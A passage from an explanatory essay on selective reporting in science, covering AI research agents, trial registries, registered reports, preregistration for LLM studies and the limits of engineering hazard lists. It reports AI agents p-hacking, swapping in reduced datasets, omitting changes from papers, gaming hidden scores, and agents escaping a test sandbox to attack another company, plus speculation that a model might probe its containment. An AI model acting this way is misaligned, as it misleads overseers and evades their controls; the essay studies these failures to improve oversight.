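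Four leading agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. If the 18 outcomes were independent, testing each once would produce at least one false positive about 60% of the time. The higher rates suggest that some agents also searched through subgroups or different statistical models. Some agents adjusted their p-values for the number of tests, but this did not solve the problem because they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

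The proposed correction relies on restarting the agent as if it had never seen the data. After the agent reports an analysis, the researchers draw many smaller samples from the original data and run the agent's code on each. They separate the samples where the analysis looks at least as good as it did originally from those where it looks worse. Then they give samples of both kinds to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, and count how often the copies choose the original analysis.

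If the copies choose it equally often in both groups, the agent wasn't choosing it because of the result, and the p-value can stand. If they choose it more often when it looks good, the p-value has to rise:

corrected p = p × (chance of choosing the analysis when it looks good / overall chance of choosing it)

Suppose the agent reports a p-value of 0.02. Its copies choose the same analysis for 60% of the samples where it gives a p-value of 0.02 or lower, and for 20% of the others. When there is no real effect, only 2% of samples should give a p-value that low, so the overall chance of choosing the analysis is about 20.8%. The multiplier is 60 / 20.8, or about 2.9, which raises the p-value to 0.058, so the result is no longer significant.

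In the simulations, this brought the false positive rate close to the intended 5%. It also detected selection by GPT-6-Luna, which had tried to restrain its own search on the immigration data but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. On data from a well-known minimum wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same analysis whatever the result.

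The method has an advantage over the m-value because nobody has to decide which analyses count as reasonable. But it needs a lot of computing, since one correction can take hundreds of agent runs. It needs the agent to choose the same analysis fairly often, which may not happen with an open request like "find me something interesting." It also doesn't account for a person who reads the first result, rewrites the prompt and tries again.

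One of its assumptions, called "Trust your agent", is that the agent describes its analysis accurately and judges correctly whether a copy has chosen the same one. A laboratory that checks results because it doesn't trust its agents would have to verify those descriptions separately. The correction also applies only to the result the agent reports. If the agent found that a model deceives people during long tasks and left this out, a corrected p-value for another finding would not reveal it.

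### Would complete logs solve the problem?

A laboratory could ask its agents to publish everything they did. Human researchers often have no full record of their failed attempts, while software can save every command an agent runs and every result it sees.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two systems that run experiments and write papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both try several versions of an experiment and use a scoring step to pick the best one. The scoring step can see results on the test data, which researchers are supposed to keep for a single final check.

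To find out whether test scores affected which version the agents picked, the researchers took five versions of each project and swapped the scores so that the worst version appeared to have the best score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst version before the swap, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the systems data in which 20% of the test labels were wrong, so a legitimate method could score only about 80%. The AI Scientist v2 twice reported 100% after using a reduced or artificial dataset instead of the full one, and its papers sometimes didn't mention such changes.

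Luo and colleagues then asked an AI model to find four kinds of flaw, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code. Half of the projects had the flaw the model was looking for.

| What the AI reviewer could see | Overall accuracy | Flawed projects it caught | Sound projects it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only, all four flaws | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Paper, logs and code, all four flaws | 74% | 78% | 30% |
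| Paper only, selective reporting | 54% | 32% | 25% |
| Paper, logs and code, selective reporting | 70% | 67% | 27% |

With the paper alone, the reviewer did about as well as random guessing. The logs helped a great deal, but the reviewer still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. At that rate, if one project in ten were flawed, only about 22% of the projects it flagged would have a flaw. Newer models might do better, but the researchers created some of the flaws by hand, and these may be easier to find than flaws that an agent hides.

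People find logs hard to read too. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact ran groups of four to six Claude agents on alignment problems for about 16 hours at a time. Each run produced a couple of hundred submissions, and the agents' descriptions of their work became harder to understand as the run went on.

In one run, the agents had to teach a model sets of linked concepts. A researcher who knew the task well reported that every agent had stayed focused, but a closer look showed that one had abandoned its own work to copy a rival and another had begun optimising directly against the hidden score. A third had noticed that the score was noisy and submitted more than ten nearly identical entries, because only its best score would count. This is a small-scale file drawer problem, since a leaderboard that shows only the best score hides the others. The best of ten equally good entries will score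 about 1.5 standard deviations above their true average.

In another run, the researcher made the opposite mistake. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post, and the researcher dismissed the whole run because they mostly resubmitted the same text to try to get a higher score. But one agent had restarted with a fresh memory and begun gathering data from an online forum. The team suspects that researchers who already have an impression of a run will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

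The team found these episodes by pausing a copy of an agent and asking it about its goals. The agents often answered frankly, though the team warns that an agent could lie. The episodes are case studies from one group, and the blog post task may have encouraged the agents to cheat by telling them which conclusion to argue for.

Software can make logs easier to read. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that extracts the choices an agent made from its code and links each one to the lines that carried it out. The tool also marks choices that appear in the code but not in the written report, though someone still has to decide which of those choices matter.

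A reader may be able to check for selective reporting without understanding the whole log. A program could count the experiments the agent launched, finished, and reported. If 60 studies finished and the report included only 40, all reassuring, a reader would at least know to ask about the other 20. The count could mislead if agents split or merged experiments, but it doesn't depend on a researcher's impression of how the run went.

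Even a complete log covers only one run. A laboratory could start the same agent 20 times and publish only the log of the run with the best result. Each step in that log would be accurate, but readers wouldn't know about the other 19 runs. To prevent this, someone who doesn't benefit from the result would have to keep a list of every run, perhaps using records of who used the computers and when.

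### Learning from a literature with missing results

Selective reporting by earlier scientists also affects what agents conclude. Suppose 100 teams test a treatment that doesn't work, and only the five teams with positive results publish. An agent that reads the literature will find five studies in favour of the treatment and none against. It could cite every study accurately and still recommend the treatment.

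In *Dead Science Walking*, a paper for ICML 2026, Chauhan argues that AI systems that learn from the scientific literature will repeat and worsen its bias against negative findings. Chauhan calls the shortage of negative findings the "null result gap" and estimates it at about 0.60 in drug discovery, 0.56 in psychology and 0.35 in cancer biology. An AI system may retrieve mostly positive studies, generate ideas that resemble them, and score those ideas with a model that learned from the same studies. Chauhan estimates that these three stages together could amplify the bias about 2.18 times.

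The figure is a rough estimate, not a measurement of any system's behavior, and some steps could have the opposite effect. An agent that tests its ideas on new data can discover that the published result was wrong. The risk is greater when the agent relies on the literature to decide what is settled, because it has no reason to run the test.

Chauhan proposes databases of negative results for training AI systems. A laboratory could build one with little extra work from its own logs, which include the experiments that its agents ran but never wrote up. The entries would need careful labels, because a failure caused by a software bug is not evidence against the idea being tested.

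## Trial registration and registered reports

Readers can tell that a study is missing only if someone recorded it before the results came in. Medical researchers do this by registering a trial, which means filing a description of it in a public database around the time it begins. Researchers in psychology and some other fields can also write a registered report, a paper that a journal accepts based on its question and method, before anyone knows the results.

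### What the regulator knew about antidepressants

When drug companies apply to sell a drug, they have to send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their trial results, including results that never reach a journal. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and searched for a published version of each trial.

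| FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as negative or questionable | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| All trials | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive (51%), but 48 of the 51 trials published in journals appeared positive (94%). The drugs' average benefit also looked 32% larger in the published articles than in the FDA's full data.

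A doctor could have checked all 51 articles without learning about the other 23 trials. Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials only because the FDA had its own list, and they could not tell whether companies and authors had failed to submit them or journals had rejected them.

### How registration works

In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members then edited 11 journals, described the problem as "selective awareness" of trials and announced that the journals would stop considering unregistered trials for publication. *Is this clinical trial fully registered?* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) restated the rule shortly before it took effect. A 2007 US law required researchers to register many trials and post the results.

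Suppose a company plans to test a new antidepressant on 400 patients.

1. The company creates a record in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry. It enters the trial's purpose, design and locations, who can take part, and the outcomes it will measure. It has to name a primary outcome, the main result by which it will judge the drug. This might be the change in patients' scores on a particular depression scale after eight weeks.
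2. Registry staff review the record and give it an identification number. According to the registry's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the record usually becomes public within two to five business days of submission. The registry keeps the earlier versions, so anyone can see later changes.
3. The company enrols its first patient and runs the trial.
4. Within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome, the company posts its results, including statistical tests and harmful side effects.
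5. If the company publishes a paper, a reader can use the identification number to find the record. If the paper emphasises a different depression scale after six weeks, the reader will see that the outcome has changed. If there is no paper, the record still shows that the trial took place.

The editors' rule and the law differ in several ways:

| | Journal editors' rule | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | Any clinical trial that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 and seeks publication in a participating journal | Most trials of FDA-regulated products with a US connection, except the earliest safety trials and small feasibility studies of devices |
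| Deadline for registering | Before the first patient enrols | Within 21 days after the first patient enrols |
| Results in the registry | Not required by the 2005 rule | Generally within a year of completing the primary outcome |
| Penalty | The journal will not consider the paper | Fines of up to $10,000 a day, among other measures |

The 21 days that the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) allows for registration make little difference to a trial that measures depression after eight weeks. They would matter in a study that produced results on its first day, because the researchers could look at the results before naming their primary outcome. The registry also accepts records for trials that have already finished, so a reader has to check the registration date as well as the registration number.

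### Fewer successes after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

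Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If the trials' researchers had been free to present those benefits as their main results, as many as 14 of the 25 (56%) could have looked successful, almost the same share as before 2000.

However, none of the earlier trials were registered and all of the later ones were, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations. The share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo had barely changed, and industry co-sponsorship was common in the later trials, which should have favoured positive results if it had any effect. But routine heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit. They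 accept this as a possible explanation and say they can't show that registration caused the decline.

Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Most of these researchers probably registered after they had started enrolling patients, which is a weaker commitment than the editors' rule now requires. They may still have named their outcomes before they saw the results.

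The 8% success rate may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a 2024 review of 120 very large trials, found that the treatment was significantly better on the primary outcome in 33 of them (28%). That is still well below the 57% that Kaplan and Irvin found in the older heart trials.

Researchers can still change their outcomes after registering a trial, but readers can find out by comparing the paper with the registration. Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford made this comparison for 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in late 2015 and early 2016. Nine papers reported their outcomes as planned. The team wrote to the journals about the other 58, and 23 of the letters were published. Reviewers and editors could have made the same comparisons before publication.

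### Missing results and weak enforcement

Many researchers still don't post their results. The FDA (2026) estimates that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the reporting requirement have no results in the registry. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Some of the results may have been held up in the registry's quality checks. Some of the trials had public funding, so the problem is not limited to drug companies.

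The FDA has rarely gone further than a warning. *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, by the law firm McDermott, counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013, only eight of which led to a formal notice of noncompliance. A fine of $10,000 a day would come to $3.65 million over a year, but the FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* showed no fine against any of the eight in July 2026. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent two more noncompliance letters in October 2026.

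The journal editors' rule is easier to enforce because editors can reject papers that break it. But this threat works only on researchers who want to publish, and a company with an unwelcome result may not want to.

Even with weak enforcement, the registry is useful because anyone can see which trials have missing results. The Bennett Institute at Oxford runs *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website that uses registry data to list overdue trials and their sponsors. It set up the site because the FDA doesn't publicly track compliance. Before registration, an outsider looking for missing results would have had to get the FDA's files, as Turner and colleagues did.

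### Accepting a paper before the results exist

Registration leaves journals free to prefer positive results. In a registered report, the journal also agrees in principle to publish the study whatever its results. The neuroscientist Chris Chambers helped introduce the format at the journal *Cortex* in 2013, and several hundred journals now offer it.

Peer review has two stages. In Stage 1, the authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, sometimes with results from a small pilot study. Reviewers decide whether the question is worth asking and whether the method can answer it. They can ask for a larger sample or a better comparison while the authors can still change the design. If the editors are satisfied, they promise to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan.

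The authors then collect and analyse the data. In Stage 2, the reviewers check that the authors kept to the plan and that the conclusions follow from the results. The authors can add analyses they thought of later, but they have to label them as exploratory. The editors can't reject the paper for having a negative main result.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

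A positive rate of 96% is hard to explain without selective reporting. If every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true and each study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a common target, only about 80% of the results would be positive. If half were true and the false ones came out positive 5% of the time, the share would be 42.5%, close to the figure for registered reports.

The main objection is that authors choose the format. Researchers who doubt a famous finding have a good reason to choose it, because the journal will publish the paper even if the effect disappears, while those confident of a positive result have less reason to accept the extra stage of review. More than half of the 71 registered reports were attempts to repeat earlier studies, and such attempts may fail more often.

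Researchers' choice of format probably explains some of the gap in positive results between registered reports and ordinary papers, but not all of it. Among the registered reports that tested new hypotheses, only about half of the results were positive. For this choice to explain the whole gap, researchers publishing ordinary papers would have to be right almost every time and run studies that almost never missed a real effect. Researchers could test this more directly by randomly assigning similar research plans to one format or the other.

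### Studies that nobody proposed

Trial registration and registered reports both help readers find studies that researchers started but didn't report. A registered trial with no results still has a registry entry, and a journal's records show which accepted plans never became papers. Neither practice records studies that nobody proposed.

Every company could register its antidepressant trials on time, keep to their primary outcomes and post their results. But if all the trials lasted only eight weeks, doctors would still not know what happens to patients who stop taking the drugs after five years.

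Registration also does little to prevent poor trial design. The law does not regulate how researchers design or conduct a trial, according to Mondaq's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*, so a company can register a trial that gives a rival's drug at an unsuitable dose. Stage 1 reviewers could object to the dose before the trial began, but only if the company submitted its plan to a journal as a registered report. They also review one plan at a time, and a good plan for a short trial gives them no reason to ask why nobody has planned a long one.

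### When an analysis takes minutes

Preregistration, which means publicly fixing the hypothesis and analysis plan in advance, works best when the data don't exist yet. In the antidepressant trial, nobody can find out which depression scale will give the best result until patients have taken the drug for weeks. An AI agent analysing existing data doesn't have to wait. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, an agent fitted 100 statistical models in about 15 minutes. It could have picked the best one, registered it as its plan, and run it again an hour later. The registration would have been correctly dated before the official analysis.

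The same problem arises when researchers use a language model to produce their data, for example by asking it to classify thousands of documents. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) points out that anyone can rerun a released model with different instructions or settings until they get the result they want.

A proposal published in June 2026 is for researchers to register their analysis before the model they will test is available. They develop the method on current models, then register the exact instructions, settings and statistical tests, along with a rule for deciding which future models are eligible. When the first eligible model comes out, they run the registered analysis on it and report the result.

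Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers. For one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was AI-generated. All the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the team took the correct share to be 0%. For the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. Since nothing had happened between the days, the later day should have had fewer calories about half the time.

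They used 11 versions of the instructions and settings on 20 models from four companies. Some versions nudged the model towards the wrong answer, for example by describing the second day as a follow-up on which people might choose healthier food.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0% AI-generated | Later day lower in 50% of pairs |
| What counted as a false finding | 3% or more | 53% or more |
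| False findings on one model | 23 | 44 |
| Also appeared on the next model | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |
| Share of all valid runs with a false finding | 12% | 24% |

The next model produced nearly three-quarters fewer false findings. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026. Seven versions had produced false findings on the previous model, but only one did on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards.

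The last row of the table, calculated from their published results, helps show what the protocol does. In the diary test, versions that had produced a false finding were hardly more likely than other versions to produce one on the next model, so searching for a favourable version gained the researcher almost nothing. In the review test, the chosen versions were still about twice as likely as average to produce a false finding. Much of the diary result may be due to the low threshold, since a fair coin gives 53 or more heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time.

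The protocol did not seem to hide real effects. When the team altered the diary data so that the later day really was lower more often, a test on the next model detected this about as often as a repeat on the same model. But someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about 10 days for the next eligible model.

A dishonest researcher could privately register many versions and report only one that survived. If ten versions each had an independent 27% chance of producing a false finding on the next model, the chance of at least one false finding would be about 96%. Thomas and colleagues note that some registration sites block near-duplicates or eventually make every plan public, and they call for a public registry of all such analyses.

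The protocol suits research that uses the language model as a measuring instrument, but it fits less well when the model is the subject. A laboratory that wants to know whether its current model deceives people can't find out by testing the next one. It could instead require the agent to commit to an analysis before the agent can see new test conversations. A laboratory can enforce this more easily than a journal can, because the laboratory controls which files its agents can open.

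### What a register of agent runs would need

A laboratory that wanted to count everything its agents had tried would need to register each run before anyone knew its result. Nobody appears to have built such a register for safety research on the scale of a trial registry, but the history of drug trials suggests some of what it would need.

Drug companies register their own trials, and some do so late. A laboratory could have the system that allocates computing power create an entry whenever an agent starts work, so that registration doesn't depend on the agent or on a researcher who hopes for a good result. Runs on outside computers would be missing from the register unless the laboratory refused to use their results.

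A registration entry should give the model version, the full instructions, the data the agent can see, the main outcome, and the rule for drawing a conclusion from that outcome. "Test whether the model is honest" is too vague, because an agent could choose almost any measure later. "Share of 500 ten-hour tasks in which the model gives its user a false progress report" is much harder to change without a reader noticing.

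An agent can start helpers, and a researcher can stop a run, change one sentence of the instructions and start again. Each attempt should have its own entry, linked to the one before it. Without these links, twenty attempts at one question could look like single attempts at twenty different questions.

Agents need to explore, and most of their runs will not test a fixed hypothesis. The register could label these runs as exploratory and require a separate confirmatory run on data the agent has never seen. Suppose an agent explores 300 methods, then registers a single confirmatory test of one of them and gets a p-value of 0.03. A reader would not need to correct that p-value for the 300 methods explored. If the agent had registered 12 confirmatory tests of the same claim, the reader would have to correct for all 12.

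Each registered run should end with a result or a reason for stopping. Someone would have to check a sample of the reasons against the logs, because a crash caused by faulty code is very different from a decision to stop after seeing bad results.

The FDA's experience suggests that a deadline without a realistic penalty leaves many records empty. A laboratory could adopt a rule closer to the journal editors' and refuse to consider any result in a release decision unless the run has a registry entry and the results of all related runs have been reported.

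The register would also have to be readable by someone outside the team that benefits from the results. Laboratories will be reluctant to publish details of unreleased models, but they could give an outside auditor a sealed copy of each entry when the run starts. The auditor could open the copies before a release decision and compare them with the results the laboratory presents.

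## Why a list of hazards cannot be shown to be complete

A register of agent runs can list every study somebody started, but it has no entry for a danger nobody thought of. Engineers who build chemical plants and nuclear reactors face the same problem when they list what could go wrong, a step they call hazard identification. They then estimate how likely each hazard is and how much harm it would do. An unlisted hazard gets no estimate, so it adds nothing to the total risk they calculate.

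One missed hazard can make a risk estimate much too low. Suppose a company runs a chemical reaction in a vessel that needs constant cooling. Two pumps supply the coolant, and either one is enough. On any run, each pump has a 1% chance of failing, and the power supply they share has a 0.1% chance. The vessel overheats if the power fails or both pumps fail, so the engineers put the risk at about 0.11%, or 1 in 900. But they have missed that the cables for both pumps run along the same tray, where there is a 0.2% chance that a fire will burn through them. The real risk is about 0.31%, or 1 in 320. Measuring the pumps' failure rates more carefully would not reveal the fire hazard.

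### Three ways to draw up the list

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s for an American nuclear missile system. Analysts start with an accident, such as a vessel overheating, and work backwards. They list what could cause it directly, then what could cause each of those causes, until they reach failures whose rates they know. The finished diagram shows which combinations of failures lead to the accident, and the analysts can use it to calculate the accident's probability.

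A fault tree covers only the causes of the accident at its top. An analyst who starts with overheating won't discover that the wrong cleaning solvent releases a toxic gas. Fault trees are also better suited to accidents caused by broken parts than to those in which every part works as intended.

The British chemical company ICI developed HAZOP (hazard and operability study) in the 1960s. A team goes through the plant one section at a time and combines guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", with properties such as flow and temperature. For the coolant pipe, "no flow" leads the team to the same pump and power failures as the fault tree, but "more flow" leads them to a different hazard. Too much cooling slows the reaction, so unreacted chemicals build up and may all react at once when the vessel warms.

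The team usually considers one deviation in one place at a time, so it can overlook accidents caused by a combination of small deviations in different places. The traditional form of the method also focuses more on pipes and vessels than on software or the instructions people give one another.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find hazards of this kind. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including software, operators and managers. For each control action, they ask four questions:

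- Could it be dangerous to leave the action out?
- Could it be dangerous to take it?
- Could it be dangerous to take it too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- Could it be dangerous to stop it too soon or continue it too long?

In the example, software turns off the coolant at a scheduled time. If a run starts late, the software will turn off the coolant in the middle of the reaction, although nothing has broken.

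STPA is less useful for hazards that have little to do with control, such as corrosion, and it does not produce probabilities.

| Method | Where analysts start | Hazard it reveals in the example | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | An accident | Both pumps fail | Accidents nobody put at the top, and accidents without a broken part |
| HAZOP | One section of the plant and a guide word | Too much coolant lets chemicals build up | Combinations of small deviations, software and organisational problems |
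| STPA | A control action | Software turns off the coolant too soon | Physical hazards that have little to do with control |

Using all three methods would produce a longer list than using any one of them, but none of the diagrams shows where the cables run. Analysts could still find the cable fire with any of the methods if someone happened to ask about the route. A method helps people search a description of the system thoroughly, but they can easily overlook whatever the description leaves out.

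### The Reactor Safety Study

Two groups of experts reviewed the same official study of American nuclear reactors in the 1970s and disagreed about how far to trust it.

The engineer Norman Rasmussen proposed estimating the risk of a reactor accident by adding up the probabilities of a huge number of chains of component failures. Stephen Hanauer, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, supported the idea but was uneasy. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he asked, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

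The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation, published the final report in October 1975. Rasmussen's team combined fault trees with event trees, which start with an event such as a broken pipe and follow what happens if each safeguard works or fails. The team put the chance of a reactor's core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per year, uncertain by a factor of five.

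Critics attacked the calculations and the executive summary. Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings. According to an NRC press release, the commission set up a review panel in July 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis.

In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and the study a substantial advance. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it understated the uncertainty in them. Lewis made the same point on television in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*.

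The panel found it "conceptually impossible" to construct fault trees and event trees that are complete in a mathematical sense. But it thought that calling every analysis incomplete was superficial, because nobody claims to cover every possible accident. It asked instead whether the study had missed anything that would change the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

Part of this question was whether Rasmussen's team had stopped calculating too soon. The team had set aside many unlikely accidents and said that together they added little. The panel had no reason to doubt this but had not checked it independently.

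The harder question was whether the team had known enough to list every significant accident. In the three years since the study, engineers had recalculated several chains of events, but no new chain had doubled or tripled the estimated risk. Some panel members still had a "nagging uncertainty" that such a chain would turn up.

By then, American reactors had operated for several hundred reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The panel argued that near-accidents of kinds the study had missed might have begun to appear, but that nobody had recognised any, except possibly a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Some members concluded that the accidents the study had missed might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten or more.

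Some invented figures show why near-accidents are informative. Suppose the reactors had run for 400 reactor-years, and there are 50 near-accidents for every core that melts. If missing accidents made the true risk ten times the study's estimate, they would be expected to cause only 0.18 meltdowns in that time, so there would probably have been none. But they would also be expected to cause about nine near-accidents, so seeing none would be strong evidence against so large an error. If missing accidents only doubled the risk, they would be expected to cause one near-accident, and there would be a 37% chance of seeing none. The record could therefore rule out a very large omission, but not a doubling of the risk, which would matter by the panel's own definition.

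One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, was less confident than his colleagues. He doubted that anyone could use the method on something as complex as a nuclear plant to show that the total probability of all accidents, known and unknown, was well below the limit set by experience.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electricity companies fund, reached a more favourable conclusion. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* reports agreement with the panel on most issues, except accidents in which a reactor fails to shut down after a disturbance and whether the study's figures were too pessimistic. EPRI claimed that the study could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four, but was most likely quite pessimistic. The industry had an interest in that answer, but omissions can make an estimate too high as well as too low.

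The Browns Ferry fire illustrates how Rasmussen's study left out both ways for disaster to happen and ways for people to prevent it. In March 1975, seven months before the final report, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled many safety systems, but the operators improvised a way to keep the reactor cool. Rasmussen's team concluded that fires contributed a negligible share of the total risk, but the Lewis panel was not convinced. The panel also criticised the study for not accounting for people's ability to adapt during an accident, which made its risk estimates too high.

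### Completeness uncertainty

The NRC now treats possible omissions as a separate kind of uncertainty. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, distinguish three kinds that arise from limited knowledge. (A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, is a study like Rasmussen's.)

The cooling example has all three. Parameter uncertainty would be not knowing whether a pump fails on 1% or 2% of runs. Model uncertainty would include not knowing whether to treat the pumps' failures as independent. Completeness uncertainty would come from the possibility of accidents that the analysis leaves out, such as the cable fire.

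An earlier NRC draft of the guidance includes two very different things in completeness uncertainty: factors that analysts know about but have no agreed method for analysing, and phenomena that nobody has recognised.

When analysts know they have left out a hazard, they can make a rough, pessimistic estimate to see whether it could affect the decision. They can't do this for a phenomenon that nobody has recognised. For the uncertainty that remains, Drouin and colleagues recommend a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action so that people notice surprises and respond to them, which helps if the first surprise is small enough to survive.

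### What the argument proves

A claim that a list of hazards is complete is a claim about everything that could happen:

L is complete if, for every way h that the system could cause harm, h is covered by an entry in L.

Finding one hazard that the list doesn't cover would show that the list is incomplete. But searching and finding no more hazards doesn't prove that the list is complete, because a search examines only the possibilities that the searchers and their methods can generate. Without a separate, complete description of what the system and its surroundings can do, no finite search can prove that those are all the possibilities.

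A useful list may be complete, but nobody can prove it this way.

Anyone can also make a list complete by making it vague. "The vessel harms someone" covers every accident, but an engineer couldn't estimate its probability or design a safeguard against it. The argument that a list cannot be shown to be complete therefore applies to lists whose entries are specific enough to use. A person who claims that a hazard "was on the list" should say how specific the entry was.

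A critic could object that the same argument would count against general scientific laws, which can't be proved by checking examples either, yet people reasonably trust laws that have survived a lot of testing. Similarly, if engineers have listed the hazards of 50 similar plants and found almost no surprises over decades, they have good reason to trust their list for the 51st.

This is a fair reply for familiar systems, and it is similar to the Lewis panel's use of several hundred reactor-years of experience. It is much weaker for a new kind of system, because there is little experience with similar systems.

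### Lists that are complete within a model

People can prove that a list is complete if they first say exactly what the system can do. In the cooling example, the power supply and the two pumps each either work or fail, which gives eight combinations. The vessel overheats in the four where the power fails and in the one where the power works but both pumps fail. Anyone can check all eight and confirm that it overheats in no others. Programs called model checkers do the same for systems with millions of states.

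The proof covers only the model of the vessel, and the eight combinations don't include a cable fire or a pump that runs at half speed. To rely on the proof, the engineers also have to assume that the real system does nothing important that the model leaves out, which raises the question of completeness again.

The exercise is still worthwhile because it eliminates oversights inside the model and puts the remaining doubt into one assumption that other people can examine. An inspector who reads "the pumps fail independently" is more likely to think of the shared cable tray than one who reads only "risk: 1 in 900".

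### Protection that does not need a name for the danger

Engineers also protect people from hazards nobody has listed. A vessel that can withstand twice its normal pressure will survive a modest rise in pressure from any cause, including causes no engineer has thought of. Most power reactors have a containment building, a strong sealed structure that should hold in radioactive material whatever has gone wrong inside.

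Many causes of reactor failure lead to the same few physical effects, so the designers of a containment building mainly have to consider how much heat, pressure and radioactive material it might have to hold. That is easier than listing every way a reactor can fail. But they still have to make a list, and an unexpected accident might exceed the building's strength or carry material out through a pipe. An earthquake might damage the reactor and the building at the same time.

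Containment can greatly reduce the risk from unlisted dangers in AI systems too. In the earlier example of twenty possible failures, there was a 34% chance that the model had at least one of the eight that nobody had studied. If containment independently prevented harm 95% of the time, the risk of harm would fall to about 1.7%.

The assumption of independence is much more doubtful for a capable AI model than for a reactor. Unlike steam, a model with an unlisted tendency to pursue its own goals might search for gaps in its containment, and the models best at hiding that tendency may also be the best at finding those gaps.

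OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, each meant to prevent or limit harm if another fails. During training, OpenAI's models run on isolated machines with no live internet access. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, which could reveal weaknesses that its engineers had not listed.

OpenAI says it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and that the model's alignment matters more as people outside the company gain access. Containment therefore protects people from unlisted hazards best before release. After release, protection depends more on whether the company was right about the model's behaviour.

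### What incidents reveal about a list

Investigators can use incident records to find out how often lists fail by comparing each incident with the list in use beforehand. The hazard might have been missing from the list, listed with too low a probability, or given a reasonable estimate and then neglected. Each of these needs a different remedy.

The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, belongs mostly to the last group. In March 1979 a routine disturbance shut down a reactor, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misunderstood the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had already identified disturbances, small losses of coolant and human error as important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities didn't adequately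 reflect this finding, a problem that a longer list of hazards would have done little to fix.

AI companies have had far less time to build such a record, but one case from 2026 allows a limited comparison. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, covers some internal uses of its models "with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms." In July, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked another company's systems. The framework's wording is broad enough to include at least part of what happened, so someone had thought of the danger in some form. But it is too general to show whether anyone had considered agents attacking another company from inside a test.

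OpenAI later said that the incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone. This suggests that the company had overestimated how well isolation would work, whether or not its list of hazards was complete.

### Safety cases and dangers that nobody listed

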